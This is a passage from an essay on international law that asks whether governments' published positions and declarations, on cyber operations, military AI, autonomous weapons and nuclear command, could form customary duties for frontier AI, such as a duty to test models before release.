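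A call for a treaty, like a promise to test, can suggest that no duty to test exists yet. If Türkiye later accused another state of breaking the law by allowing an untested release, that state could ask why the world had needed a new legal framework. Demands for a treaty in the UN cyber talks raise the same problem. Türkiye could reduce this risk by saying that a convention would make the existing duty to prevent serious harm more precise.

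### Would a treaty do better?

Treaties are often slow. The continental shelf convention took fifteen years from first drafting to entry into force. States have been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention for more than a decade. At that pace, a treaty's definition of frontier AI could cover none of the most dangerous models by the time the treaty applied.

Treaty negotiations can move much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It entered into force the following month. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses the possibility that an international AI crisis might lead to negotiations. But relying on a crisis is an unattractive plan because the first serious AI accident might be very large.

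A treaty that left out the countries with the leading developers would also have little effect on frontier AI. This is a serious obstacle because the United States opposes global rules on AI. The treaty's members would face the same competitive disadvantage as a state that makes a binding promise alone. They could restrict trade with outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol does for ozone-depleting chemicals, but they would struggle to do this to a country that supplied their chips or most capable models.

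Norman and Trachtman see custom as a way around some of these refusals, because it can form without every state's express agreement. A government can stay outside a treaty by doing nothing, but it has to object to stay outside a customary rule. This helps bind the many states with no strong view on AI. It helps much less with a major power that opposes the rule, because that government can easily object and its resistance may prevent a general custom from forming.

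Declarations can complement a treaty by preparing the way for it. Norman and Trachtman suggest that custom can guide the later development of more specific treaty rules, and declarations played that role before the treaties on outer space and the continental shelf. Even when governments suddenly wanted a binding rule after Chernobyl, the convention's negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985 on reporting radioactive releases across borders.

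## Have the cyber positions produced agreed rules?

Cyber operations are the best test of whether states can settle the law through declarations, because governments have tried this for more than a decade. A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's systems. No treaty sets out which cyber operations states may carry out against one another, so many governments have published positions on how existing law applies. All UN members have accepted that international law covers what they do online, but they agree on very little about what it forbids.

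### From expert reports to a permanent forum

The UN General Assembly has had the subject on its agenda since 1999, as Gronke and Steinbrecher recount in *International law* (2026). It first left the detailed work to small groups of government experts, who could adopt a report only if they all agreed. In 2013 one of these groups accepted for the first time that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology.

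In 2015 the next group listed the most important principles, including sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes, respect for human rights, and the bans on using force and on intervening in other states' internal affairs. It also drew up eleven voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts online. This norm closely resembles the duty in *Corfu Channel*, but because the experts listed it as voluntary, states can argue that it is only advice when the harm is digital.

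The fifth group failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how the law applied. Cuba objected to references to self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict because it thought they would help turn cyberspace into a battlefield.

A sixth expert group and a working group open to all UN members then worked in parallel from 2019 to 2021. The working group's report carried particular weight because every member state accepted it by consensus. The expert group's report was more detailed and came with the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), which contains papers by 15 states, including Britain, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States.

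A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. The number of states joining its discussions of international law rose from 44 in the first session to 73 in the last, and many moved from general statements to detailed legal argument. The final report includes little of this discussion and mostly repeats language from earlier reports or the UN Charter. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that followed the talks, called international law arguably the most divisive issue in them.

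A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has since taken over. It held its first substantive meeting on 20–24 July 2026, and its specialist groups are due to start meeting on 7 December. It works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* concludes that the disagreement about whether states need new rules has simply moved to a permanent venue.

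### How a state writes a position

A position can take several forms. Britain's attorney general first gave the British view in a speech, the Dutch government wrote a letter to parliament, and the French Ministry of Armed Forces published a paper. The foreign ministry usually has to get the defence and justice ministries and the intelligence agencies to agree on the text, since it may limit what they can do or complain about. Germany told the July 2026 meeting that drafting a position takes a lot of time and coordination, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

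Governments often revise their positions. Estonia published its first in 2019 and is now reviewing it for the third time. More states are also adopting positions, including Latvia, whose cabinet approved one on 1 December (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Cabinet of Ministers approves Latvia's position*, 2026).

States hope that publishing their positions will make their behaviour more predictable and reduce the risk that another government misjudges them. Some also value the drafting itself. Mauritius said that preparing its position had brought its legal, technical and diplomatic staff together, with help from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

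Small states may not have the staff to draft a national position. Kiribati sent three people to the July meeting, and one of them was the official who would have to draft its position while also doing "everything else". Kiribati's silence is therefore poor evidence of agreement.

*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states with published national positions. Two regional texts bring in many more states. The African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members in January 2024, and the European Union issued a declaration for its 27 members later that year. The *EU Statement* (2026) therefore says that over 100 states have published positions "individually or collectively".

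The total of 103 states can be reconstructed from the lists in Gronke and Steinbrecher, which contain 37 national positions. Fifteen are from EU members and one is from Kenya, an African Union member. Adding the other 21 states to the two organisations' 82 members gives 103. For 66 of these states, a regional text is the only published position. Regional texts are evidence of opinio juris, but weaker evidence of what each government thinks. The African Union (2024) encourages its members to publish their own statements, describes its text as non-exhaustive and says its views may change.

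### Applies, but how?

Governments agree that international law applies to cyberspace, but they disagree about what to presume when applying it. Many presume that every existing rule applies online unless there is a good reason why it should not. Costa Rica took this view in its 2023 position, reasoning that international law applies to all human activities, whatever technology they involve. The position is quoted in CCDCOE's *Applicability of international law*, a collection maintained by a NATO-linked research centre in Estonia.

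Israel wants lawyers to examine each rule before applying it online. It told the July 2026 meeting that they should not presume physical-world rules apply there in the same way, particularly when the practice behind a rule comes from one kind of activity. This position is close to Pomson's test for applying older practice to a new activity.

Cuba and Venezuela also reject "automatic" application, but they conclude that states need a treaty, which Israel firmly opposes. A government can therefore endorse the statement "international law applies" whether it expects many duties to follow or very few.

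#### Can a cyber operation breach sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said sovereignty was a fundamental principle but did not contain a specific rule against cyber operations. In the British view, an operation that involves no force is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on intervention. The Netherlands replied in 2019 that respect for other states' sovereignty is an obligation in its own right. France agreed that year and set a low threshold, saying any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach French sovereignty.

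The disagreement matters most for operations that are harmful but not coercive. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency copies files from a ministry's server without damaging anything, and in a separate operation disables a private factory's computers for a week. The published texts suggest these answers:

| | Copying the ministry's files | Disabling the factory's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not a breach of sovereignty | Unlawful only if it breaks another rule |
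| United States | Not unlawful merely because the server is abroad | May be unlawful in some circumstances |
| Netherlands | Unclear | Probably a breach |
| France | May be a breach | Very probably a breach |
| African Union | A breach | A breach |

The best precedent for a rule is *Corfu Channel*, in which Britain lost on this point. After its ships struck the mines, the British navy cleared more mines from Albanian waters without permission, and the International Court of Justice held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain can answer that its ships were physically present, while a hacker works from abroad. That distinction is reasonable for copied files but much less persuasive for the factory, where the foreign agency has produced the same effect as a saboteur inside the building.

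Support has grown for treating sovereignty as a binding rule that a cyber operation can breach. In the second working group, Austria, Brazil, Estonia, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand and Viet Nam described it this way, and the African Group said something similar. Israel warned against using the working group to settle the question. The working group's final report says only that an operation below the level of force "may" be contrary to principles such as sovereignty.

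Even the supporters of the rule have not agreed on a threshold of harm. The African Union's text sets no minimum, so it would outlaw ordinary digital spying, which governments do constantly. Costa Rica told the July 2026 meeting that physical damage, loss of functionality and interference with governmental functions can all make an operation legally significant. Most supporters would probably accept that list, which would cover the factory but not necessarily the copied files.

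#### Due diligence

Governments also disagree about whether they must stop private hackers who operate from their territory. Czechia, Denmark, France, Japan and Thailand told the second working group that due diligence is an obligation. Britain wanted to discuss it alongside the voluntary norms. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a due diligence duty specific to cyberspace existed. South Africa told the July 2026 meeting that a state must take reasonable steps once someone notifies it of harmful activity from its territory.

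The states that accept the duty do not all agree on what it requires. Thailand and Egypt tie it to what a state is able to do, while Colombia said in July 2026 that it should apply equally to all states, whatever their technological development. These views could partly be reconciled if every state had the same duty to make a reasonable effort and capacity affected only what was reasonable, as the International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion. The working group did not attempt this in its final report, which mentions due diligence only as a topic on which states expressed diverse views.

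These disagreements make it harder to rely on due diligence for frontier AI. Governments that do not accept a duty to stop criminals from using servers on their territory will not readily accept a duty to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

#### Intervention in another state's affairs

The ban on intervention is less controversial. It forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its choice of government. In the working group, Estonia, Mexico, Singapore and Thailand gave election interference as an example.

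States have not settled what counts as coercion. Changing the vote count clearly does, because it takes the decision away from the voters. Publishing a candidate's stolen emails may influence voters just as much, but it leaves them free to decide. New Zealand acknowledged in July 2026 that the threshold for coercion is "less settled" than the ban itself. For Britain, which recognises no separate rule on sovereignty, that threshold can determine whether an operation is lawful.

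#### Countermeasures by other states

A state targeted by an unlawful cyber operation may take a countermeasure, such as disabling the server that the attacker used. Most governments with published positions accept this, but they disagree about whether other states may do it for the victim. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that uninjured states could take countermeasures to support an injured one. Without such help, a small country might have a right to respond but no means to do it.

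France rejected this the same year, saying that only the injured state may act. Canada considered the idea in 2022 and found too little state practice or opinio juris to support it. Costa Rica endorsed it in 2023, at least when the victim asks for help or when the attacker has broken an obligation owed to all states. The International Law Commission deliberately left the question open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the cyber positions have not settled it.

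China thinks discussing countermeasures may be premature while states disagree about how to establish who carried out an operation. Russia and Iran want any accusation to come with technical evidence. Australia, Denmark and France say international law does not oblige the accuser to publish evidence, although Australia adds that a careful government will not make accusations lightly. If the accuser keeps its evidence secret, other states cannot easily tell a lawful countermeasure from an unprovoked attack.

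#### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law limits what the parties to an armed conflict may do, chiefly to protect civilians. Most governments say it applies to cyber operations during a war. China, Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia have expressed strong reservations, arguing that applying it could legitimise the military use of cyberspace. The majority's answer is better because humanitarian law can restrict conduct in a war without authorising the war, as it does on land when it prohibits bombing hospitals.

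The opponents nevertheless kept humanitarian law almost entirely out of the reports. Although thirteen states from five continents submitted proposals and an international Red Cross conference adopted a resolution by consensus in 2024, the working group's final report noted only that states held diverse views on the subject.

States within the majority also disagree with one another. If an army deletes a city's tax records during a war, it may have attacked a civilian "object", which the law protects. France thinks civilian data can have this protection. Israel thinks only tangible things can be objects, so the deletion would matter only if it had further physical effects. China made a more practical point in July 2026, saying that the involvement of large technology companies in conflicts makes it harder to tell civilians from combatants.

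### What states do when someone attacks them

Published positions are evidence of opinio juris, but custom also needs practice. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) compared the *Tallinn Manual* with how states had reacted to eleven cyber operations carried out since 2013. The manual is a set of rules that academics and other experts compiled at the invitation of the NATO-linked centre in Estonia. Its first edition appeared in 2013 and a much longer one in 2017.

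The cases included some of the best-known operations of the period:

- In 2014 hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and leaked its files. President Obama blamed North Korea but called the attack "cyber-vandalism", a term with no meaning in international law.
- In 2015 the United States discovered that someone had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. The director of national intelligence named China as the leading suspect, but the government did not claim that the theft was unlawful.
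- In 2016 hackers stole and leaked emails from the Democratic National Committee during the presidential election. Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior", without naming a rule of law.
- In 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Several governments blamed North Korea, again without identifying a legal rule that it had broken.

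Efrony and Shany found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and concluded that states had an uneven interest in making the law certain. Attackers denied what they had done, while victims often stayed silent or kept their accusations vague. They traced this to three habits: states treated the legal rules as optional, conducted their real disputes on a separate and mostly secret track, and were more willing to enforce the law against the gravest attacks. Efrony and Shany thought states might take more interest in the rules if they needed to coordinate their responses.

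The study is strong evidence that expert rules had not yet changed how governments spoke about attacks. It is weaker evidence about the national positions, because most of them did not yet exist. Gronke and Steinbrecher count only three states that had published one before 2019, and twelve that did so in 2021 alone. To find out whether governments now follow their published positions, someone would have to repeat the comparison with more recent operations.

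Later events suggest only a modest change. *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2020) argued that public accusations about cyber operations could help build international law, but noted that accusers had rarely invoked it. In February 2020 Britain, the United States and others blamed Russian military intelligence for an attack on thousands of Georgian websites. Britain called it an attempt to undermine Georgia's sovereignty, but presumably meant this as a political accusation rather than a legal one, because it still denied that any rule on sovereignty existed.

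Albania reacted more forcefully in 2022, when it cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack on its government services. A state may cut relations for any reason or none, so the decision shows how seriously Albania took the attack but not which rule it thought Iran had broken. Sanctions and expulsions of diplomats usually leave the same uncertainty. Governments probably like these measures partly because they can use them to punish an attacker without making a legal claim that might later restrict their own agencies.

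### What secrecy does to custom

Secret conduct cannot contribute to custom, and governments hide most of their own cyber operations. When someone exposes one, they usually deny it.

A government's denial that it carried out a cyber operation is hard to interpret. The government might believe that the operation would have been unlawful, or it might only want to avoid retaliation and protect its methods. It has not claimed a right to carry out such operations, so its conduct is poor evidence that the law permits them. It also has not pleaded an exception to a rule, which would have helped to confirm that rule.

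Victims also have reasons to stay silent. An accusation may reveal how their intelligence agencies identified the attacker, or that the attack went unnoticed for months. Victims may also be doing the same thing themselves, and a government that hopes to steal another state's files will hesitate to call such theft illegal. After the theft from the Office of Personnel Management, the US director of national intelligence said one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for what they had done.

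The public record therefore consists mainly of position papers and a few accusations, while the conduct they describe remains hidden. This makes Wood's warning against counting statements twice especially relevant. In its position paper, Denmark gives limited state practice as one reason the law remains unclear.

### Existing law or a new treaty?

The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and many others think existing law is adequate and states should concentrate on applying it. In July 2026 the United States told the Global Mechanism that it would not support language suggesting that new binding obligations were needed. It called some proposals to discuss international law a "stalking horse for treaty-making", according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

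Russia wants a UN convention on international information security, and Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsor the proposal. Russia says that voluntary norms cannot secure compliance or settle differences of interpretation. China, which submitted a broader paper on cyber governance to the July meeting, called the proposal a very good basis for discussion. Algeria accepts that existing law applies fully but still wants a treaty, because it thinks the speed of attacks and the difficulty of identifying attackers require more precise rules.

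Russia and Iran both cite the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and had 78 signatories by July 2026. Iran argues that nobody would have negotiated it if existing law had been enough. The convention is weaker evidence for this than Iran suggests, because it mainly helps police investigate criminals across borders, which requires agreed procedures that customary law could hardly supply. Existing rules already largely answer the separate question of whether one government may disable another's power grid.

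France objects that the keenest supporters of a new treaty are flouting existing law, referring chiefly to Russia's war against Ukraine. This is good reason to doubt that Russia would keep to one. But the objection does not address Algeria's position, because Algeria also complains that the rules are unclear and does not have Russia's record.

Other governments disagree less than the main speakers do. Brazil sees no contradiction between applying existing law now and adopting special rules later, and Egypt and Indonesia are also open to new rules. The Pacific Islands Forum wants to delay treaty talks until its members have the lawyers to take part. Kiribati said that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken nearly all its delegation's capacity, and that its networks "were not one day better defended" at the end.

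The positions Russia and the United States take in this disagreement also do little to turn voluntary norms into customary law. Russia says that voluntary norms should become binding, which implies that they do not bind anyone yet. By saying that existing law is sufficient, the United States accepts that some rules bind it but leaves most of their content open.

### What the positions have achieved

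The clearest legal result is that a government can no longer plausibly argue that its cyber operations are outside the law. Even Cuba, one of the most determined critics of the majority's approach, said in July 2026 that it disputed only how international law applied, not whether it did. An accused state now has to deny the facts or defend its conduct under some rule, and other states can test that defence.

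The positions have probably also strengthened the case that sovereignty is a binding rule online. No other government has rejected it as plainly as Britain, and governments in several regions support it. But a court deciding the factory case could apply *Corfu Channel* without finding a new customary rule for cyberspace. It could use the positions to show that most governments that have spoken see no reason to treat damage through a network differently. In this respect, the cyber record gives more support to the view that declarations spell out existing duties than to the view that they create new ones.

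States agree much less on collective countermeasures, where their positions contradict one another, and on due diligence, where important states doubt that the duty binds them at all. Israel told the July meeting that such wide differences call for care before anyone asserts that a particular position reflects existing law. Although Israel has an interest in keeping its options open, its caution is justified on these two subjects.

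Some governments have also tried to limit what others can infer from the process. In July 2026, Brazil repeated that nobody should treat the absence of a formal protest as acceptance. This makes it harder to base customary law on the silence of the many states that have published nothing. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by stating whether a paper is meant as evidence of customary law, an interpretation of a treaty or only a contribution to debate. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports on a study urging states to be clearer about this.

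The practical benefits are clearer. Governments have trained lawyers, worked through realistic scenarios and compared their answers. They have a better idea of which operations might provoke a legal response from a particular state. They have also set up a directory of contacts for officials to use during an incident, though it came from the UN talks on confidence-building and does not depend on the legal positions.

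There is little sign that any of this has reduced attacks. The European Union told the July meeting that malicious activity by states and others was increasing in "scale, severity, sophistication and impact". There might have been more without the legal work, but nobody can measure that. A government that wants to steal secrets or disrupt an enemy still has a good chance of avoiding proof and punishment.

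Governments writing positions on frontier AI could avoid one weakness of the cyber papers by addressing specific cases from the start. Agreeing that international law applies to AI would be easy but would settle almost nothing. A government could instead say whether state A would break the law by allowing the release of an untested agent that then disabled a water plant in state B. Other governments would then have a definite answer to accept or dispute. Conduct might also be easier to check than in cyberspace, since companies usually announce their most capable public models. But they can use a model internally without announcing it, and a government that relies on one for intelligence work will have the same reasons for secrecy as it has for cyber operations.

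## Have statements on military AI moved towards law?

Governments have come closest to repeating the cyber process on military AI. The UN has twice asked them for their views, and dozens of states have endorsed a declaration that the United States first published alone. Most of their statements are policy, but in the talks on autonomous weapons some governments have also made claims about what existing law requires.

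### Two UN requests for national views

In December 2023 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on lethal autonomous weapons systems. There is no agreed definition, but some governments use one based on the Red Cross's: a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. By May 2024, 42 UN members, including China, Russia and the United States, had replied individually, as had Palestine, according to the contents list of the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Two joint replies added another 17 states, making 60, and the European Union also replied.

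These governments recalled that international law is "fully applicable" to such weapons. Many also wanted humans to keep control over the use of force. They suggested, for example, that an operator should understand the weapon, be able to limit where and how long it operates, and be able to switch it off. But the replies also included the view that "meaningful human control" was not a useful idea and that no single standard would suit every case.

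A year later the General Assembly asked about other military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence and planning supplies. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) contains replies from 31 member states and the European Union. China, Russia and Britain replied, but the United States did not.

Governments that contributed to the 2021 cyber compendium had been asked how international law applies. The General Assembly's later request on military AI asked instead about "opportunities and challenges", which a government could discuss without taking a legal position. One of the few firm legal claims in the summary of the replies is that existing treaties forbid using AI to develop biological weapons. Because that duty comes from treaties, repeating it is weak evidence of customary international law.

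UN officials also summarised the replies without naming which states held each view, using phrases such as "several States". The summaries therefore show roughly which ideas are common, but a lawyer would need to quote a state's own reply to show that the state has accepted a duty.

Governments talk about policy far more than law when describing their work on military AI. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR helped run in 2025. It groups states' national priorities under eight headings. Only one mentions international law, which it pairs with "ethical guidelines", while the others cover matters such as risk management, procurement and training. Of the nine kinds of good practice that states shared, one concerns legal compliance. For instance, one state had set up a unit in its armed forces to check that military AI complies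 with humanitarian law.

This is a count of topics, not governments, and Afina does not name most speakers. Participants in every region called compliance with international law a priority, but a government statement that doesn't explain what compliance involves is little help in identifying a rule.

*Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) describes fuller accounts that four governments gave at a UNIDIR conference in March 2025. The Dutch talked mainly about managing data, and the United Arab Emirates about developing technology with foreign partners. Singapore presented its principles that military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. China spoke about the lack of trust between major powers, which it blamed partly on export controls. All four were mainly explaining policy. In its principles, for example, Singapore sets a standard for its own armed forces but makes no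 claim about what other states owe it.

### The American declaration

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, on the last day of an international summit in The Hague. Washington wanted to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail" than the summit's own statement, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). The declaration called on states to:

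- use military AI in line with international law
- make its design and data open to audit by their own defence staff
- test it for its intended uses
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways
- keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In November 2023 the United States, with other governments, relaunched a revised text that no longer mentioned nuclear weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

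From the start, critics thought the declaration was too weak. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, urged the United States to negotiate binding law instead. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, called it a missed opportunity and asked how anyone would enforce it.

The United States described the declaration's measures as best practices that were not legally binding, so the endorsements did not turn them into promises. States that endorsed the clause on international law did accept that they already have legal obligations when they use military AI. But the revised text refers to each state's "respective obligations", and each government can decide for itself what those are. The testing clause is even weaker evidence of customary law, since a state that tests a targeting system because it endorsed the declaration is following good practice,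 not a rule it believes to be law.

The declaration has also become harder to cite as the American view. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* points to a 2025 national security strategy that promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and to a January 2026 Pentagon memo on adopting AI faster. An army can adopt AI quickly and still test it, so these documents do not necessarily contradict the declaration. But they show how easily a new administration can change the emphasis of a text that created no legal duty.

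### The military AI summits

The summit in The Hague was the first in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding text, but the major powers have gradually stopped supporting them. The United States and China both backed the first in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* recounts that both declined to sign in 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at that year's summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed.

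The 2026 text recommends that national policies comply with international law, and that armed forces record how they make decisions when they use automated weapons, so that someone can be held responsible (heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither recommendation would restrict an army much. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, nevertheless said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", since each government fears that an enemy will ignore the limits that it accepts.

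A state may refuse to sign a political text because it dislikes the forum, the hosts or another paragraph, without rejecting the law mentioned in the text. The refusals still make it harder to argue that states with the most advanced military AI accept the recommendations as rules. Many of the states Afina heard from prefer to hold these discussions at the UN.

On 15–17 June 2026, the UN held its first meeting on military AI in general, though it was only an "informal exchange" (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that such meetings could lead to a permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to develop joint norms.

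### Human control over nuclear weapons

Some nuclear-armed states have made a more precise commitment to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said a human would remain "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, and Britain said it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. That year the two countries and France told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use these weapons.

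China accepted part of this in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the three Western states' commitment because it does not mention the information behind the decision. A president could order a launch based on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles, and a human would still have made the decision. If lawyers count only what all four states share, the common standard requires a human to make the decision but does not require anyone to check the warning.

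Russia had not made a similar commitment by then, although an American official had publicly urged both China and Russia to do so in May 2024. Russia's nuclear doctrine gives its president the decision to use nuclear weapons. This puts a human in charge, but it describes how Russia organises its command and contains no commitment to other states about AI.

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore accepted at least human control of the final decision. This commitment has wider support among the states concerned than the pledge against anti-satellite missile tests does, but the statements are weak evidence of opinio juris. The three Western states presented their commitment as consistent with long-standing policy rather than legally required, and Biden and Xi spoke of a "need", which could be purely practical.

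A court that followed the more cautious decisions since 1974 would probably find that the statements do not bind these states as unilateral promises. The statements are public and fairly specific, and the words "we will maintain" are at least as firm as those the French ministers used in 1974. But the link to existing policy suggests that the governments meant to reassure others without accepting a new legal duty.

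There is also very little state practice that lawyers could use. Nuclear command systems are so secret that other states cannot tell whether humans control them. Leaders have a selfish reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, so even perfect compliance by all nine nuclear-armed states would not show that any of them felt legally obliged.

In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but most nuclear-armed states did not vote for it. They may have been trying to keep other states from influencing how they run those systems, rather than defending a right to let a machine launch a missile. Still, the vote makes it difficult to treat the resolution as evidence of a rule they accept.

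### The talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus and last adopted a protocol in 2003.

An expert group under the convention finished three years of work in September 2026. Its report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. Russia and the United States insisted on weakening it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version covers only humanitarian law rather than all international law. It also omits references to the design and development of weapons, and to whether they are predictable, reliable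 and explainable.

On 29 October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for states to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The convention's members met in Geneva the following month to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker during the week:

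- Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a "draft protocol" ready by 2028.
- By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon it proposed a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and add new rules only where appropriate.
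- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group therefore has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework once the drafting is finished. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

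Losing the word "protocol" matters more than losing the word "negotiate". A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty, and the General Assembly used that word when it set up the committee that wrote the cybercrime convention. But without the word "protocol", Russia and the United States can now wait until 2028 and then refuse to make the text binding.

#### Do the talks show opinio juris?

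The 163 votes were for starting negotiations, and a government can want a ban on autonomous weapons without believing that one already exists. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST. Those states may have made it harder to argue that customary law already includes new limits, since the majority in Geneva said that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The Turkish president's call for an AI convention has the same drawback.

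Russia has made a more useful legal statement while resisting a treaty. It argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, so it cannot easily claim later that a weapon was outside the law because no human chose the target. *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, finds a consistent message in UN documents that existing law governs military AI throughout its life cycle. This shared view is probably the best evidence of opinio juris on military AI, and it comes from both supporters and opponents of a treaty. But governments can agree that existing law applies and still disagree about what it allows an army to do, as with international law in cyberspace.

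The September report is a little more specific, because the expert group linked human control to compliance with humanitarian law. If an army sent out an unsupervised drone that could not tell soldiers from civilians, another state could cite the report as evidence that the army had broken existing law. It could not use the report to show that a human must approve every shot, because the group did not agree on that. The report therefore helps to interpret an existing duty but does not create a new one.

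Established practice on autonomous weapons may also support a permission more clearly than a prohibition. Afina and Mannsperger mention the Goalkeeper, a gun that Dutch warships have used for almost 25 years. It can shoot down incoming missiles largely by itself, although it uses an older kind of algorithm rather than AI. Several states told the UN that such defensive systems had caused no legal controversy for decades. Navies operate them openly, and other states have had plenty of time to object, as they had with Norway's coastal lines before the 1951 fisheries case.

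That is reasonable evidence that the law allows a ship to defend itself with an automatic gun, but it is little evidence about an AI drone looking for people in a city. The gun's software follows fixed rules, and its target is an incoming missile rather than a person who might be a civilian. On Pomson's test, these differences are large enough that a lawyer should not count practice on one weapon as practice on the other.

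Recent wars may soon provide closer precedents. Human Rights Watch cites a growing number of reports that armies already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield. If governments acknowledged this use and other governments accepted it, the case for a prohibition would weaken while the experts were still drafting. But armies have good reasons to hide how autonomous their weapons are, and secret use would not count towards customary law.

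The experts' text could matter even if it never becomes binding. If states described some of its provisions as restating existing humanitarian law, courts and governments could use those provisions as evidence of customary law. This may be why some delegations cared so much about whether the text would "codify" the law or create it. A treaty that states described as entirely new would bind its members more firmly, but it would be poor evidence that states outside it already had the same obligations.

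### Can any of this apply to civilian models?

Governments agree that the law covers military AI largely because war is already heavily regulated. An army must distinguish civilians from soldiers whether or not its weapons use AI. No comparable body of rules covers the release of a general-purpose AI model, only the general duty of due diligence. So a state that says humanitarian law applies to AI has accepted far fewer limits on civilian models than it may seem.

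Another difference is that a state is responsible for what its own army does, while private companies build most frontier models. A government can promise not to use a weapon, but to keep a promise about untested models, it also needs laws to control its companies.

States have also treated military and civilian AI separately. The General Assembly's 2024 request covered only the military domain, and the American declaration concerns military use. A government that endorsed testing for a targeting system did not thereby accept testing for a chatbot, even if the same company makes both. Relying on that endorsement in a dispute about a civilian model would give it a meaning the government never intended.

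The closest military equivalent of testing a model before release is the legal review of a new weapon. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to assess whether a new weapon would break international law. Some states outside the treaty also carry out reviews, including the United States, which does so under a Defense Department directive. Scholars still disagree about whether the duty has become customary law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*.

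This is a discouraging precedent for hopes that testing frontier models will quickly become a customary duty. A treaty has required weapon reviews for nearly fifty years, and states can benefit from them directly because a review may stop an army from buying something it cannot lawfully use. The American reviews add little to the case for custom because a domestic directive requires them, and AI testing required by a domestic statute would raise the same difficulty.

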